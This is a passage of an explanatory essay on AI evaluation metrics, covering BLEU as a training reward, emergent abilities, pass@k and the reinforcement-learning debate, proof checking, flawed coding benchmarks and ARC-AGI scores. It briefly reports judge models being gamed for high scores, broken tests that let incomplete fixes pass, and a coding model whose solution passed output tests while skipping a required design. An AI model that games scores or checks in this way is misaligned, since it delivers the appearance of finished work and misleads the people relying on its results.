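FD-loss improved the images as well as the scores. The clearest case is JiT-L, a generator designed to remove noise over 50 steps. In a single step, it produced images that made no sense, with an FID of 292. After training on FID alone, its single-step images were recognisable, with an FID of 0.77, although some had artefacts. Inception features are a poor guide to fine differences between good images, but they easily distinguish a picture of a dog from a meaningless blur.

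BLEU has also proved more useful than its history suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it as a reward for following instructions, an open-ended task for which many researchers had dismissed it. They first compared BLEU's choices with those of real users who had picked between two chatbot answers to the same request. With one reference written by a strong language model, BLEU agreed with the users more than 72% of the time, and with five references it agreed 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9% when a very small model wrote the references, so its performance depended heavily on their quality.

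They then trained three language models on 5,000 requests for which the starting model's answers had low BLEU scores. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. These are average scores on four benchmarks, graded by a model judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
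| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |

BLEU worked nearly as well as the reward model for the larger Qwen model and slightly better for Llama. The random reward did not help, so the improvement depended on which reward was used. The BLEU-trained Qwen model also did better on an automatic fact check for two of three datasets.

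The human evidence is weaker. Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. The first person judged the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. Those figures include ties, so the second person preferred the reward-model version's answer in the other 47.5%. Both people co-wrote the study, although they had not seen the answers before or set up the comparison. The results suggest that the two versions were of similar quality, but they can't rule out a modest difference.

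The result seems to conflict with the poor correlations that Reiter found for BLEU outside translation. One likely reason is that the reward only has to rank eight answers to the same request, which is easier than what a general metric has to do. Many of the starting model's answers also had faults that reduce word overlap. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18 on BLEU, and an answer with wrong figures scored 0.10. BLEU worked much worse for maths, where the same result can be written in many ways.

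### When a crude metric is a safe target

In the example with *x* and *y*, training on the score helped up to 0.5 and did harm after that. A metric can therefore be a safe target for only a limited amount of training. Training is safe for longer when the metric measures the system's main faults. This was true of a language model that often ignored instructions and of a generator that produced meaningless images. It was less true of the best translation systems and image generators, because the metrics measured most of their remaining faults badly.

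The outputs a system is likely to produce also matter. A scrambled sentence can get a good BLEU score, but a modern language model almost never writes one, so training has few chances to make such sentences more likely. The weaker models of the 2010s produced broken text more often. Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models as well as better references and training methods. They also went through the 5,000 training requests only once, so their results don't show that BLEU would remain a good reward in a much longer run.

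A more sophisticated metric can be optimised further before higher scores stop meaning better output, but there is still a limit. For example, people have found ways to get high scores for bad answers from models used as judges.

Since the training score can't show when to stop, developers need a second measure that they do not optimise. For the generator that Gao and colleagues trained, this was the CLIP-based distance, which rose while the Inception-based distance fell. The second measure should differ substantially from the first. At WMT, xCOMET-XL was a poor check on a system trained with the closely related xCOMET-XXL. If developers use the second measure repeatedly to choose between versions, it gradually becomes a target as well.

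Human comparisons are the best check if a team can afford them. A team training a translator on a metric could save a version every few hours and ask people to compare a few hundred translations from successive versions. If people stop preferring the newer version, the team should stop training, even if the metric is still rising. The translations should include kinds of text that were not used in training, because a reward calculated only on news articles does not show whether the system is getting worse at translating conversations.

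## Scoring reasoning: final answers, steps and proofs

Training on a score is safer when a program can check whether the output is right, as it often can in maths and programming. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Suppose a question asks for 16/64 in its simplest form, and the model solution reads "Divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4". Here are three answers:

| Answer | ROUGE-1 F₁ | Final answer | Reasoning |
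|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/3" | 89 | Wrong | Ends in an error |
| "Cross out both 6s to get 1/4" | 38 | Right | Unsound |
| "Halving top and bottom four times leaves 1/4" | 24 | Right | Sound |

Word overlap ranks them exactly backwards. Exact match on the final answer rejects the first, but it can't distinguish the other two. The second method works only by luck, since crossing out the 3s in 13/34 would also give 1/4, which is wrong.

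Every common way of scoring reasoning makes mistakes in both directions:

| Score | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a model solution | A near-copy with one wrong number | A correct solution by another method |
| Exact match of the final answer | A lucky guess or unsound method | The right answer in another form, such as 0.25 |
| Success in any of *k* attempts | A problem with one lucky guess among hundreds | A problem the model would solve with more attempts |
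| Grading of steps | A false step that the grader misses | A valid step that the grader finds unfamiliar |
| Running tests on code | Code that fails in cases the tests don't cover | Working code with an unexpected function name |
| Formal proof checking | A valid proof of a statement that doesn't say what people intended | A sound proof written in ordinary language |

### Sudden abilities

Exact match can also make steady progress look sudden. Around 2022, researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the metric.

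Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, then

$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L}\qquad\qquad\text{expected wrong tokens}=L(1-p)$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

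Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 points to exact match, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, adds 49. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model with an exact-match rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is not really true, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

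Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores rose abruptly with model size. But scores for the same outputs improved smoothly when they were based on the number of edits needed to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

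They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth.

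Finally, the researchers deliberately created a jump using networks trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs. As the networks got larger, the average squared error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. BLEU and ROUGE-L can also exaggerate progress. In simulations, both fell sharply when the share of wrong tokens rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

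Some jumps, however, still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) studied two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only once the error in predicting the training text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary.

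The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks where jumps remain, such as modular arithmetic. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the typical step between models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model scores far higher than the others.

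Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps were impossible, so these findings limit their argument but do not refute it. An abrupt rise in exact match alone is weak evidence that a model has gained a new ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump persists with other metrics, subsets of the data and prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. Exact match can still be the right measure for users, because a sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant. But it is a poor measure for forecasting when a model will become useful, because it hides earlier progress.

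### Success in any of k attempts

Exact match usually scores one attempt per problem. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. To estimate it, researchers generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

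A model with a lower pass@1 can have a higher pass@*k*. Suppose model A solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, while model B solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Model A's average pass@1 is 11%, compared with 45% for model B. Model A is ahead from nine attempts onwards, and its average pass@256 is almost 100%, while model B can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

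A high pass@*k* is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Tests can do this for code, but a student with 256 different answers to a maths problem doesn't know which one is right.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

This crossover started a dispute about how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and earns a reward each time a program finds that its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

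On maths, code and problems with images, the trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

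On the 2024 AIME exam, the original model could solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. For two of the problems, the researchers measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that it was likely to produce such solutions itself. They concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@*k* at every *k* they tested.

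Guessing is a problem with this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. For the original model, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and to 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous AIME case. The pattern was the same for code, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

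Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@*k* still overstated the original models' reasoning ability. They counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each attempt several times. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than the original at every *k* up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the original model's training data was collected.

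They also explained why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let *q* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the share of those that reach the right answer, and β the share of unsound attempts that do. The average reward is μ = *q*α + (1 − *q*)β, so

$$\alpha-\mu=(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)\qquad\qquad\beta-\mu=-q(\alpha-\beta)$$

If *q* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts receive 0.49 more than that on average and unsound ones 0.21 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This fails if a flawed method reaches the right answers more often than sound reasoning does.

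The calculation doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues would also expect sound solutions to become more common. The AIME results are more relevant, but they come from one pair of models and depend on a small judge model that sometimes gave contradictory verdicts. The trained model also did not improve on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on maths problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes a lot of physics and free-form answers. If so, what the model learned did not generalise far.

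Pass@*k* also cannot show that a model is incapable of solving a problem. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.3%, but the rate may not be zero. It is therefore hard to tell by sampling whether a model has gained an ability or a very rare solution has become common.

Work from 2026 suggests that both outcomes occur. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely on problems the model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can leave a model unable to solve problems it previously solved only occasionally.

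*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that such losses are sometimes unavoidable. In its mathematical model, many problems share the same strategies. Once strategies have become specialised, any change that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

That loss can be small compared with the gain. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems that it had previously failed, and failed one that it had previously solved. So reinforcement learning can extend the set of problems that a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. The claim by Yue and colleagues is better read as a finding about the models and training methods they tested.

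### Grading the steps

An examiner who reads the whole solution can reject the crossed-out 6s. Such grading can reveal a lot that final answers don't show. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those correct answers.

People are slow at grading steps, and models are unreliable at it. A grader also has to decide how much detail a solution needs, since a skipped step may be routine or may be the hard part of the problem. Yue and colleagues left out their ambiguous AIME case for this reason.

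*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs. The models had substantial difficulty writing rigorous proofs, although similar models had impressive scores on AIME, which checks only final answers. A high AIME score was therefore weak evidence that a model could write proofs.

That result is now out of date. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. This contest also requires full proofs, and only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV. Models have since proved major conjectures, with a computer checking the proofs.

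### Formal proof checking

In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The checker doesn't compare the proof with a reference, so surface overlap doesn't affect the result. For example, one proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* treats odd and even *n* separately. Another writes the sum as *n*(*n* + 1) and notes that one of two neighbouring numbers must be even. The proofs share little wording, but the checker accepts both. It rejects a copy of either proof that contains one false step, though BLEU would score that copy highly. Persuasive writing may sway a human or a model judge, but it doesn't affect the checker.

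For an open problem, a checked proof also rules out simple copying, because no proof existed for the model to memorise. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published that proof in Lean, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

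These proofs are strong evidence of what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, because the problems were new to the developers as well as the models. But a proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds on similarly hard problems, or how much people helped. Alpöge, for example, guided the approach for part of the work.

A proof checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement has its intended meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Translating a theorem about ordinary subtraction using this operation may produce a different theorem, which could be false or much easier to prove. A theorem is also trivially true if no number satisfies its conditions. Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though not every line of the proof.

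The checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem matters or whether its proof helps anyone understand it. A proof of 17 million lines can be certain and still explain little to a mathematician. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer. Both versions pass, although the shorter one is presumably easier to study.

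### Testing code

Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers because they run a program only on selected inputs. They can also depend on details that don't matter. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

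OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one problem, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

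The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the remaining failures. Further gains might show that the hidden requirements were in a model's training data, and OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had memorised some of the problems or solutions.

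OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

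Even good tests don't show whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts, would accept the code. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, as human contributors usually do, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do.

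FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is designed to measure what maintainers would accept. Maintainers wrote the criteria for tasks from their own projects (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Besides ordinary tests, the graders run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail. They also use a language model to adapt tests to different function names, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

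In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to route every warning message through a new function. It used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, each long warning would be split between two places. The maintainer's criteria therefore blocked the solution.

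Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on requirements that a developer should infer without being told. If a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, a good solution fixes both. These are some of the scores:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
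|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the earlier version and by 28 on the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

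A solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so these percentages are not the share of changes that a project would accept. Language models grade some of the criteria, so their biases may affect the scores. The criteria also reflect particular maintainers' preferences, and the 68% in METR's study suggests that another maintainer might accept some of the solutions that score zero. A zero can mean that the code doesn't work or that it works but would be awkward to maintain, so a developer choosing a coding model should look at which criteria the model failed.

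## Tests designed to measure generalisation

A test score shows how well a system performs, but not how much training or built-in knowledge it needed. If two students both get 90% in a Spanish exam, one after a month of study and the other after five years, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. Chollet proposed measuring this efficiency in machines, and defined intelligence as the rate at which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

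### Chollet's formula

The formula uses algorithmic complexity. *H*(*a*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *a*, and *H*(*a* | *b*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b* as input. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it.

Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and *F* the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. *I*₀ is the learning system before it trains on the task, *Iₜ* is the system at training step *t*, and *dₜ* is the data it receives at that step. Chollet then defines priors (*P*), experience (*E*) and generalisation difficulty (*GD*):

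$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid I_0)}{H(S)}\qquad E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\Big[H(S\mid I_t)-H(S\mid I_t,d_t)\Big]\qquad GD=\frac{H(S\mid F,I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience adds up the new, relevant information in the data at each step. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting system and *F*. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that *F* explains, but his formula gives the share left over.)

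*F* can fall short because the simplest rule for old cases may fail on new ones. In Chollet's example, a program learns from two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores the two examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

The full formula averages over a scope, which is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that the evaluator cares about:

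$$\text{intelligence}=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here θ is the level of skill required on task *T*, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. A system that succeeds after only half its possible courses of training therefore gets about half the credit.

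Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and three systems all learn to perform the task equally well:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | *GD*/(*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Program with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner has to receive the same 800 bits of information twice, so its experience counts as 1,600 bits. The third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits, so it has only 100 left to learn. An ordinary benchmark would give all three the same score.

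Nobody can calculate these values for a large language model. They depend on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute in general, so exact values cannot be calculated even for a small system. For a language model, one would also need to know how much of each task's solution its billions of parameters already contain. Chollet called fully quantifying prior knowledge "generally impractical" and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and giving them the same small amount of experience.

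### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, on that principle. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to choose the size of the output grid and draw it. In one task, a diagonal line has to continue until it hits a red obstacle, then bounce off. Only an exact match counts, and the original rules allowed three tries. The score is the share of tasks solved.

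The rules involve only objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some psychologists believe people understand from birth or soon after. The grids contain no words or pictures of real things. People wrote most of the tasks by hand, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format, but its tasks require more reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

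*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the human baselines. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The ARC-AGI-2 result shows that people can solve every task, but not that a typical person would score close to 100%.

Neither score includes cost. The foundation instead plots scores against cost and limits the computing that contest entries can use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks with a small, 4-billion-parameter model.

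### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple games on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out what each action does and how to win, then apply that knowledge to increasingly difficult levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which gives a rough measure of how much experience it needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rules. If people need *h* actions for level *l* and the AI needs *a*, then

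$$s_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^{2}\right)\qquad\quad\text{game score}=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,s_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of levels and *k* is the number that the AI completes. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

Squaring increases the penalty for extra actions. An AI that completes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking for longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

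A typical person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people completed each one. It reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) were complete solutions, and ARC Prize made those games easier than the private ones. In one game, only 2 of 12 people reached the end. The human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

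### Scores in late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. These are some of the figures in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
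| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 was within a few points of the later leaders on the first two tests but scored only 7.8% on the third. A high score on the grid puzzles was therefore weak evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar game.

Part of that gap came from the way the foundation ran the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two general settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an equally large effect for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 in *Results*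 is close to the higher score, so the table above probably shows how models score with their developers' own memory tools.

With those tools and the longest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people, although the foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient even after they could finish the games.

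The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency in actions only. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Chollet's formula would also count any relevant knowledge that GPT-6 Astra gained from its earlier training as priors, which the score doesn't include. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

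### How developers could train for the puzzles

In 2019, Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that looked capable of solving ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. By 2024, the best contest entry had reached 53.5% by further training its model on each task's own examples.

OpenAI's reasoning models then made rapid progress. ARC Prize (2025) described ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark to pinpoint when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". A year later, the foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that it believed leading models had overfitted to the first two ARC-AGI tests, intentionally or not.

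Keeping the test tasks secret did not prevent this. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. With enough of them, every private task will closely resemble something in the training data, even if none is copied exactly. The test then measures what Chollet calls local generalisation rather than broad generalisation.

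The foundation's evidence is suggestive. Its prompts gave grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The model's training data clearly included ARC data. This is unsurprising, since the foundation publishes many of the tasks, and it doesn't show how much of the score came from training on ARC-style tasks. The claim that reasoning models had moved beyond memorisation could still be true of late-2024 models even if later ones were trained heavily on such tasks.

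Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, and he thought ARC met this condition. It did while people had to invent each puzzle, but the same test stopped meeting the condition once models could write and check puzzles themselves.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. It also checked for games that were too similar to each other, which was probably the case if one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Early experiments supported this approach. Researchers built software to help Claude Opus 4.6 play a few public games, which raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. The score stayed at 0% on another game, which the researchers had no access to when they built the software.

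These precautions make simple copying an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. But the model could still have been trained extensively on invented games of the same type, and outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's training data. The score is good evidence that the model can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence that it could do the same in a setting nobody had prepared it for.

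### Problems that need longer solutions

Another way to stay ahead of the training data is to use problems that need more complex solutions. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, call success on such problems complexity out-of-distribution generalisation. If *K*(*x*) is the complexity of the simplest solution to problem *x*, every test problem has to satisfy

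$$K(x_{\text{test}})>\max_{x\in\text{training}}K(x)$$

and the model has to do as well on these problems as on simpler ones.

For example, a model can memorise that the Roman numeral IV is 4 and XX is 20, but to read LXXXIX as 89 it has to combine several additions and a subtraction. Complexity can also come from the structure of the problem. A model that has learned to answer "What colour is the smallest ball?" might be asked what someone in a crowded picture is holding, and first have to identify that person by where they sit.

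Longer inputs are not necessarily more complex. Counting a long row of identical letters takes no new reasoning, while a three-sentence logic puzzle may take a lot. Samiei and colleagues also distinguish their idea from tests that recombine familiar parts in new ways, because those tests usually limit how many parts a solution needs.

A model can score lower on complex problems even if it has not memorised its solutions. Suppose it follows the right method but makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and any mistake ruins the answer. It will solve about 90% of ten-step problems (0.99¹⁰) but only 37% of hundred-step ones. If a model solved 90% of ten-step problems and almost none with eleven steps, that would be much stronger evidence of memorisation. Researchers therefore need to test several levels of complexity and check whether the score falls gradually or suddenly.

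Samiei and colleagues argue that more data alone can't solve the problem, because some test problem will always be more complex than any in the training set. No dataset can therefore cover every case, but a model might still learn a general method from a limited dataset, as children do with long multiplication.

The approach is also hard to apply to commercial models. Outsiders rarely know the most complex example in the training data, and nobody can calculate the true complexity of a solution. Counting steps is a practical substitute, but the count depends on which solution is used. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one takes 99 additions, but the formula 100 × 101 / 2 takes only a few steps. The count also depends on the tools available, since multiplying two long numbers takes many steps by hand but one line of code.

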